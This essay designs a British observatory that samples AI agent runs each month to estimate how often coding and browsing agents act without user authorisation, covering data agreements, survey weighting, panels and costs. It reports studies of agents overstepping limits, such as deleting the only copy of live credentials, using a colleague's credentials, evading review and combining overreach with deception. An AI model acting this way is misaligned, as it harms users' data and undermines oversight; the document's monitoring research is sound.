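A data access agreement sets the terms on which a data holder lets outsiders analyse its records. Most of the terms of an agreement covering data on AI agents could be copied from existing schemes or based on lessons from their failures.

| Term | What the agreement should require | Failure or safeguard behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | A named list of fields, including instructions, tool calls and versions of the model and harness | The DSA never defines "data" |
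| Retention | Operators keep logs for an agreed period, and the observatory keeps its results | EU rules stop companies from adding their own deletion requirements |
| Changed definitions | Advance notice and a period when both versions run | Platforms must give vetted researchers logs of changes |
| Completeness | Regular comparison with a second record | Facebook's dataset left out half its US users |
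| Privacy | Only totals leave the company | Sentinel's partners keep patients' records |
| Publication | The company may point out errors and private details but can't block results | Vetted researchers must publish free of charge |
| Continuity | Notice before withdrawal, overlap with any replacement, and a final set of results | Twitter and CrowdTangle closed off their data |
| Security | Individual logins and a record of who opened what | EU rules require both in secure environments |

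The list of variables matters because a company can follow an agreement while supplying very little data. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit the missing definition of "data" by treating it as ready-made, anonymous totals. An insurer could similarly report how many letters its agents sent and leave out the instructions that made some of those letters forbidden. The DSA requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller considers the ones published so far superficial.

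Sentinel's coordinating centre tests every new batch of data for missing values, contradictions between tables and sudden changes since the last batch. These tests would show a problem if half the insurer's runs disappeared in December, but they would not detect runs that the insurer had always left out. The agreement therefore still needs the second record to check for completeness.

Totals can reveal private information too. Suppose the insurer reports 500 forbidden letters for all its handlers, and 497 in answer to a query that leaves out one small office. Anyone with both figures can tell that the office accounts for the other three. Withholding small counts would not help, because both totals are large. The observatory could limit this risk by running a fixed set of queries each month and reviewing any new query against the old ones, but this would slow its investigation of new kinds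 of failure.

The right to publish needs precise wording. The contracts in Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers let them publish unwelcome findings, but the company still altered or removed some categories. An agreement could give the company 30 days to identify private or dangerous details and have an independent reviewer settle disagreements. Goanta and Iamnitchi also point out that other scientists can't check a result if nobody may share the data behind it. Sentinel publishes many of its programs and results, so outsiders can at least examine the method.

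A contract can't stop a company from leaving for good. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online* that platform data have become harder to obtain just as governments are introducing measures that researchers need to evaluate. Sentinel's partners also take part voluntarily. If the travel agency in the example withdrew, the overall rate would fall from 0.053% to 0.044% even though no agent had improved. An observatory that had kept the agency's past totals could recalculate earlier months without the agency and show that the trend was flat.

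### What companies object to

Companies say that their logs contain trade secrets. Under the delegated regulation, commercial concerns may justify stricter conditions of access but not an automatic refusal. A query that returns two totals also doesn't reveal how an agent works. The totals may still be sensitive, because competitors can infer from the number of runs how much business a company is doing. The observatory could publish combined figures for at least five operators, but then customers would not learn which operator had the worst rate.

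Platforms also argued that users' data were too sensitive to give to researchers, who might handle them carelessly. Weller replied that the same platforms regularly sell such data. That casts doubt on the platforms' motives, but researchers have mishandled data. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a university researcher's app collected the data of millions of Facebook users, which then went to a political consultancy. Sentinel addresses this risk better than Weller's reply does, because outsiders never receive the records and so can't pass them on.

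Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A coordinator's request under Article 40 legally obliges the company to share the data, which gives it a basis for doing so under EU privacy law. A company that joined an observatory voluntarily would have to find another basis. It would also be creating evidence against itself, because a customer's lawyer could ask for the count of forbidden letters. US medical law offers a partial solution. Since 2005 it has generally kept hospitals' reports to patient safety organisations out of lawsuits, but not the original medical records, so injured patients can still prove their case. A similar law for agents could protect the totals sent to an observatory and leave the insurer's own logs open to the courts.

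Collecting everyone's logs in one place is a security risk, because the logs may include passwords and a single break-in would expose every operator. Leaving the logs with the operators avoids this risk, but the operators must then run an outsider's program on sensitive records. The insurer's staff should be able to read the program first and run it on a computer with no internet connection. Reading it would show them what the observatory is looking for, so the operator should seal copies of the logs before the program arrives.

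## A worked design for an agent observatory

Suppose Britain sets up an observatory to measure, each month, the share of runs by coding and browsing agents in which the agent takes an action its user did not authorise. Coding agents write and run software, and browsing agents act on websites. Suppose also that people and organisations in Britain start 100 million of these runs a month. That total is hypothetical, like every other figure in the design that has no named source. The survey would cover the coding agents that the insurer's programmers use, but not claims agents that only draft letters.

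### Defining an unauthorised action

The observatory counts runs, so a run with three unauthorised actions counts once. Whole sessions would be a poor unit, because a long session has more chances to go wrong than a short one. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 20,574 coding sessions that developers had made public. The median session in a command-line tool had five user messages, but one in twenty had about 59 or more.

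An action is unauthorised if the user's instructions did not explicitly or implicitly allow it, and it either changed something or read from a listed sensitive place, such as a password file. Considering whether to delete a file, without deleting it, does not count. This definition comes from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on harmless requests. In one test, the user asked for help tidying a folder, and three of the four products deleted the only copy of a set of live credentials.

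People will disagree about what an instruction implies, so reviewers should mark the ambiguous cases, and the observatory should publish one rate that includes them and one that excludes them.

The reviewers also have to read the run instead of waiting for a complaint. Tang and colleagues counted only the problems that a developer objected to, which leaves out any that nobody noticed. Their language model flagged 29,896 problems, and a second check rejected almost half for lack of evidence. The observatory would also need a second check, with people reviewing a random subsample. It could then correct its estimated rate of problems for the remaining errors, as researchers correct disease rates for errors in testing.

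### Combining four incomplete lists

No list of runs exists to sample from, so the observatory samples seats. A seat is one user's, or one automated job's, continuing access to coding or browsing agents. Four frames each list some of the seats:

| Frame | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts at AI companies | Most hosted agents | Open-weight models on users' own machines, and companies that refuse |
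| Organisations on the national business register | Staff and automated jobs, including those with private tools | Personal use, and use that the IT department doesn't know about |
| Operators of hosted public tools | Agents on home computers that call those tools | Agents that use other tools |
| Consenting users | Personal use of any model | Everyone who does not volunteer |

The organisations matter more than one would expect from their number of runs. According to *How are AI agents used?*, AI companies probably don't monitor the highest-stakes uses of agents, whereas a regulator can require a bank to describe such uses.

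Many seats appear in more than one frame. An insurer's programmer with a Claude Code account is on both Anthropic's list and the insurer's, and so has two chances of selection. Here is what happens with two frames:

| Where the seat appears | Runs | Unauthorised | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts only | 40 million | 40,000 | 0.10% |
| Both | 40 million | 40,000 | 0.10% |
| Organisations only | 20 million | 80,000 | 0.40% |
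| All | 100 million | 160,000 | 0.16% |

The company accounts alone would give a rate of 0.10%. Adding the estimates from both frames would count the middle row twice, giving 200,000 unauthorised runs out of 140 million. The count would be 25% too high, and the rate, at 0.14%, would be too low. To avoid this, the observatory divides each sampled run's weight by the number of frames that list its seat:

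weight of a run = 1 / (chance of selection from that frame × number of frames that list the seat)

Each frame then contributes half of the middle row, and the total comes to 160,000 out of 100 million.

Lohr (2025), in *Multiple frame methods for combining data sources*, points out that this doesn't require matching records between lists. The statistician only needs to know whether each sampled unit could also have come from the other list. For agents, the statistician could usually find this out by asking the seat's owner a short question and checking the account settings. But if the insurer's staff don't know which supplier hosts an agent, its runs may get the wrong weight.

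The overlap also provides a check, because samples from the two frames should give about the same rate for seats that appear in both. If Anthropic's accounts gave 0.05% for those seats and employers' records gave 0.10%, at least one source would be wrong. The check would miss an error that affected both sources equally.

More data can make the estimate worse. Suppose one company counts the violations in all its runs, which are half the national total, and the observatory gives that count the same weight as its own random sample of 200,000 runs. By Lohr's formula, the combined estimate becomes less accurate than the sample alone once the company's reported rate is off by about 0.02 percentage points. If the true rate were 0.16% and the company reported 0.13%, including its count would make the estimate less accurate. The observatory should therefore use companies' lists to draw samples, and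 use their violation counts only for comparison.

Volunteers have no known chance of selection, so the weighting formula does not work for them. They supplied *SWE-chat* (2026) with almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 software projects, but the paper describes them as early adopters. The observatory would base its main rate on the other three frames and publish a second, less certain rate that uses volunteers to represent seats missing from all three.

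### A panel that changes a little every month

The US government measures unemployment with a rotating panel of homes. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Population Survey*, interviewers reached about 54,000 homes a month under the design that began in 2014. The sample has eight groups, each representative of the whole population. A group takes part for four months, leaves for eight and returns for four more. Each month one new group enters and another returns, so 75% of the sample is the same as in the previous month and 50% is the same as a year earlier.

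The observatory could copy this schedule with eight groups of 5,000 seats. A seat that entered in January 2027 would take part through April, be left out from May through December, and return from January through April 2028. Each month the observatory would read five randomly chosen runs from each of the 40,000 seats, or 200,000 in all. A seat with twice as many runs would be twice as likely to be selected, so every run on a list would have roughly the same chance of being read.

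Overlap helps because some seats have more trouble than others month after month. In a comparison of two entirely new samples, part of the difference comes from having drawn different seats. Keeping most of the seats removes some of that noise:

variance of the monthly change = 2 × variance of one month's rate × (1 − overlap × correlation)

If the same seats' results in successive months have a correlation of 0.5, a 75% overlap cuts the variance of the estimated monthly change by 37.5%. The panel of 40,000 seats then measures monthly change as precisely as new samples of 64,000 each month would. It measures the average over the whole year less precisely than new samples would, because it includes fewer different seats.

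People or companies may behave differently once they know someone is watching. The Census Bureau's *Basic CPS Household Nonresponse* acknowledges that time in the sample affects survey conditions. Since every group is representative, the observatory can compare the newest group with the others each month. If, month after month, new seats show a rate of 0.20% and seats in their fourth month show 0.12%, being in the panel is probably changing the results.

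While agent use is growing, the observatory should add a random sample of newly opened seats to the older groups each month, because a group drawn in January contains no seats that opened in March. The observatory can make larger changes to the lists gradually. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics scheduled the switch to its latest sample of homes from April 2025 to July 2026, replacing one group a month.

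### When an updated agent is still the same member

The US survey samples addresses, not the people who live there. If a family moves out, the next family answers the questions. A panel of agents needs a similar rule, because a supplier may update the model several times in 16 months. The seat corresponds to the address:

| What happens | The seat | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model or harness | Same member | Same agent, new version |
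| The user gives the agent new tools or permissions | Same member | Same agent, new version |
| The user switches to a rival product | Same member | New agent |
| The agent makes temporary copies for one task | Same member | The copies' actions belong to the original run |
| A permanent copy starts taking its own tasks | The original stays, and the copy gets a new seat | New agent |
| A colleague takes over the account | Same member, with a note | Same agent |
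| The account closes | Leaves the panel, with a recorded reason | No longer in use at that seat |

When an agent copies itself, the copy gets a new seat, which joins the panel only if a later draw selects it. Otherwise an agent that copied itself a thousand times could fill the panel with its copies.

An agent's recorded version has to include its harness as well as its model. Qu and colleagues ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in several harnesses and recorded rates of unauthorised action from 1.1% to 27.7%.

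Because the observatory records both the seat and the version, it can find which seats a rise came from. Suppose the rate among the 30,000 continuing seats goes from 0.16% to 0.20%. If 24,000 seats kept the same version and stayed at 0.16%, while the 6,000 that were updated went from 0.16% to 0.36%, the update is the likely cause. But those users might have started giving their agents riskier tasks at the same time, so the observatory would then run its fixed tests on both versions.

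### Why 10,000 agents can be worth 196

If a model tends to ignore a certain kind of instruction, all its instances are likely to ignore it. A second instance therefore adds less information than an instance of a different model would. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, define the design effect as the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have with a simple random sample of the same size. The formula for samples that come in clusters is the statistician Leslie Kish's, as Lynn and Gabler note. For agents grouped by model, it is:

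design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of instances per model, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two instances of the same model. With ten models, 1,000 instances of each and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or 50.95. Dividing the 10,000 instances by 50.95 gives an effective sample size of about 196.

A ρ of 0.05 is plausible. Among harnesses that let agents act without asking, Qu and colleagues measured violation rates from 5.4% to 27.7% for different combinations of product and model. If the rates were spread evenly over that range, ρ would be about 0.03. It could be much smaller in everyday use, where violations are rarer.

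More instances of the same models barely help, but more models do:

| Models | Instances of each | Total | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 196 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,681 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 6,897 |

However, these figures assume that the models are a sample from a larger set. If ten models handle nearly all of Britain's runs, the observatory can include all ten, and differences between models then add no sampling error to its estimate of how often agents broke limits this month. The figure of 196 applies to broader questions, such as how models in general behave or what next year's models will do. Ten models provide little evidence about other models, even if the observatory watches many copies of each.

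The US survey includes 506 large areas automatically and draws another 346 at random to represent the smaller ones. An agent observatory should likewise include every widely used model and take a random sample of the rest, giving the more heavily used ones a higher chance of selection.

Different models aren't fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Both studies measured wrong answers or forecasts, not unauthorised actions. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, also cautions that such findings depend on which models and questions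 researchers choose and how much agreement they would expect from independent models. Still, if the observatory can add one more model, one from a company not yet included will probably be more informative than another version of a model it already has.

The design takes only five runs from each seat because runs from the same seat are also alike. In Tang and colleagues' data, 51.9% of sessions that followed a problem session had a problem too, compared with 33.6% of those that followed a session without one. The difference implies a correlation of about 0.18. At that level, 25 runs from each of 8,000 seats would provide as much information as about 37,000 independent runs, while five from each of 40,000 seats would provide as much as about 115,000.

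Without a per-user limit, a few heavy users can dominate the results. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents evading review in 1.9% of public sessions, and almost half of those cases came from one user.

Browsing agents may need a larger share of the sample to get a usable rate of their own. Suppose they account for 20% of runs and the observatory gives them half the sample. Kalton and colleagues use the same split for a country with two regions, where 2,000 interviews count as only 1,471 for the national figure. Applying that loss as well reduces the observatory's 200,000 runs to about 85,000 effective ones. A measured rate of 0.16% would then have a margin of error of about 0.03 percentage points. Multiplying the two losses is only a rough guide, and the observatory should recalculate both from its first few months of data.

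### What it means to see nothing

Some violations will be too rare to appear in the sample. If an event has probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the "rule of three". If no agent deletes a database in 10,000 independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%.

If the 10,000 runs come from ten models with the design effect of 50.95, the sample rules out only rates above 3/196, or about 1.5%, instead of 0.03%. This limit applies to models in general. If the ten models were the only ones in use and the observatory sampled runs of each at random, 0.03% would be closer to the correct limit.

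The full survey has about 85,000 effective runs, so seeing no deleted databases would put the upper limit on the deletion rate at 0.0035% of runs. At 100 million runs a month, that limit still allows for about 3,500 deletions a month. The observatory should therefore publish the upper limit, not just a count of zero.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the search was before drawing conclusions from zero events. If the classifier catches 80% of deleted databases, the limit rises by a quarter. If the harness's log omits some kinds of action, the rule gives no limit for them. Qu and colleagues had to combine two records because agents could read and edit files with built-in tools, whose use the record of commands did not include.

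### Three other sources of evidence

The monthly rate would exclude fixed tests, incident reports and outside searches, though each can still explain a change in the rate or reveal an error in it.

If the survey's rate rises while the fixed test results stay level, harder or riskier tasks are a likely cause. The observatory can apply the cumulative-sum rule to the test results to catch slow declines. It can also plant known violations in test runs to measure how many its classifier finds.

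The tests should start from real work. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut real coding sessions partway through and had another model continue them by writing the user's messages and the tools' replies. A judging model compared the results with other real sessions and chose the continued sessions as more realistic 42% of the time. It chose the original sessions 43% of the time, and scenarios that a model had written from scratch 29% of the time.

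Test results can't replace the survey, because they depend largely on the choice of scenario. In Lim and Neo's tests, the share of sessions showing the behaviour they were looking for ranged from 1% to 94%. Agents used a colleague's credentials without permission in at most 6% of runs, but they took action when they had only been asked a question far more often.

Incident reports can reveal events that a sample would miss. An event that happens once in ten million runs would occur about ten times a month in Britain but probably wouldn't appear in the sample for years. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. When a new kind of case appears, the observatory can add it to the classifier's instructions and search the runs it has kept.

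The observatory should not use the number of reports to estimate the rate of unauthorised runs. In drug safety, official guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. But the survey can show what share of unauthorised runs people report. If reports doubled while the survey's rate and the number of runs stayed the same, that would mean people had become more willing to report.

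Outside searches look for agents that none of the frames lists. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes combining agents' visible output with other traces, such as spending on computing infrastructure. For every agent a search finds, the observatory should check whether any frame could have included it. If several could not have been included, the observatory should attach a warning to the monthly rate and add a new source to the frames, although the search can't show how many more such agents exist.

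### Who would run it, and at what cost

In the US employment survey, the Census Bureau conducts the interviews and the Bureau of Labor Statistics produces the unemployment rate. Britain could divide the work similarly, with its statistics office drawing the sample and collecting the results, and UK AISI designing the tests and investigating changes. Neither agency should fine companies based on their answers, because that would give companies a reason to hide violations.

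Regulators would still benefit from a monthly national rate. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators need continuing visibility of agents in use, as well as staff and technical infrastructure. The rate would provide some of that visibility, and a regulator could use its own powers to investigate a rise.

The observatory should set its publication rules before it has any results. It would publish figures on fixed dates, with margins of error, refusal rates and the share of estimated runs that each frame covers. Companies would see the figures at the same time as everyone else, apart from the short privacy check in their data access agreements. The observatory would use any new definition or classifier alongside the old one before replacing it.

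Monthly rankings of models would be a mistake. At a rate of 0.16%, the 200,000 runs contain about 320 violations, or 32 per model if they are split equally among ten models. Each model's count would have a margin of error of at least 35% either way, so results for individual models should cover at least three months.

A rough annual budget might look like this:

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
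| Automated reading of 2.4 million runs | $0.1 million | 100 times Clio's price per conversation |
| Human checks of 48,000 runs | $0.7 million | 15 minutes each at $60 an hour |
| Recruiting volunteers | $0.3 million | 525 a month at the American browsing panel's $50 each |
| Monthly tests of ten products | $1.2 million | 1,090 runs each, at $9 a run |
| Staff of 30 | $4.5 million | $150,000 each |
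| Payments to operators for running queries | $2.0 million | Assumption |
| Total | $8.8 million | |

People are the main expense, so halving the number of runs would save little. The real total could easily be twice this estimate if operators needed new software or long tests cost more than $9 a run. The US National Science Foundation's $15.7 million grant for the National Internet Observatory would pay for this design for less than two years.

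The funding has to last longer than that. A seat takes 16 months to finish its two spells, and measuring a trend takes several years. The UK infection survey closed after about three years, and the US wastewater network lost more than a quarter of its sites. A ten-year commitment from the government, with a review halfway, would be safer than annual grants. A levy on AI companies could pay for it, provided the Treasury collected the money and the companies had no say in how the observatory spent it.

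### Objections to the design

Some users will reasonably regard the observatory as surveillance, because a browsing agent's log can contain bank statements, medical searches and messages from people who have never heard of the study. To limit the intrusion, the design leaves logs with the company or employer that already holds them and collects only totals. Lohr notes that summary figures are enough for combining frames. The observatory would also read only one run in 500.

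But something still has to read that run, and sometimes a person will, so users should be able to refuse, even though refusals make the results less accurate. The US survey fails to interview about 13% of eligible homes, partly because of refusals. If 13% of seats refused and their agents broke limits three times as often as the rest, a true rate of 0.20% would appear as 0.16%. An error of that size seems acceptable if it lets users refuse.

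Companies may also try to improve their results without improving their agents. The observatory chooses runs after they have finished, so it is hard to treat watched runs differently, and comparing new and old groups may expose a company that has identified the panel's seats. It would be easier to change what counts as authorised. A supplier could ask every new user to tick a box that permits "any action needed to complete the task", and almost nothing its agents did would then be unauthorised.

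The wording of permission does affect what agents do. When Qu and colleagues removed a statement of what the user allowed from otherwise identical requests, Claude Code's rate of unauthorised action rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. A supplier that helped users to state their limits clearly would deserve credit for a lower rate. To distinguish such help from the tick-box, the observatory should ignore blanket permissions and judge each action against the user's request for that task. It should also publish how often agents finish their tasks, because an agent that refused every task would have an unauthorised action rate of zero.

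The panel's members are seats, so it can continue even if agents change too fast to be followed individually. A user who tries three products in four months is still one member, and those switches are part of what the observatory is meant to measure. Rapid change is a bigger problem for the return visit a year later. At the American browsing panel's dropout rate, few volunteers would still be there, so volunteers should serve a single four-month spell. The observatory should also drop the second spell for other seats if few of them remain after a year. Doing so would make year-on-year comparisons somewhat less precise, but monthly comparisons would still work.

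The hardest objection to answer is that $8.8 million a year would do more good if spent on safeguards. An observatory prevents nothing by itself, and one promising safeguard, a harness that asks before continuing, already exists and can be switched on without a national survey. In Qu and colleagues' tests, that harness had rates of 0.2% to 4.5%, well below the rates for most of the more permissive harnesses.

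How well it works outside a test is less certain, because experienced Claude Code users often approve every action automatically. The observatory could show whether a safeguard lowers the rate in ordinary work and keeps doing so after users tire of the questions.

Whether that is worth the money depends on how much a violation costs. At 160,000 unauthorised runs a month, Britain would have 1.92 million a year. If each cost $20 to fix and the observatory's findings helped prevent a quarter of them, the saving would be $9.6 million, slightly more than the budget. If each cost $2, the saving would be $960,000.

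Tang and colleagues' data suggest that most cases do little harm. About 90% of the problems only wasted developers' effort and reduced their trust, and 11 of the 16,118 did damage that was hard to reverse. If unauthorised runs followed the same pattern, about 1,300 a year in Britain would do such damage, and preventing it would be the main reason for the observatory. Britain should therefore pay first for backups and approval steps that prevent this damage. Meanwhile, it could test the survey on coding agents at a few dozen organisations, and expand it only if the results change which safeguards those organisations use.
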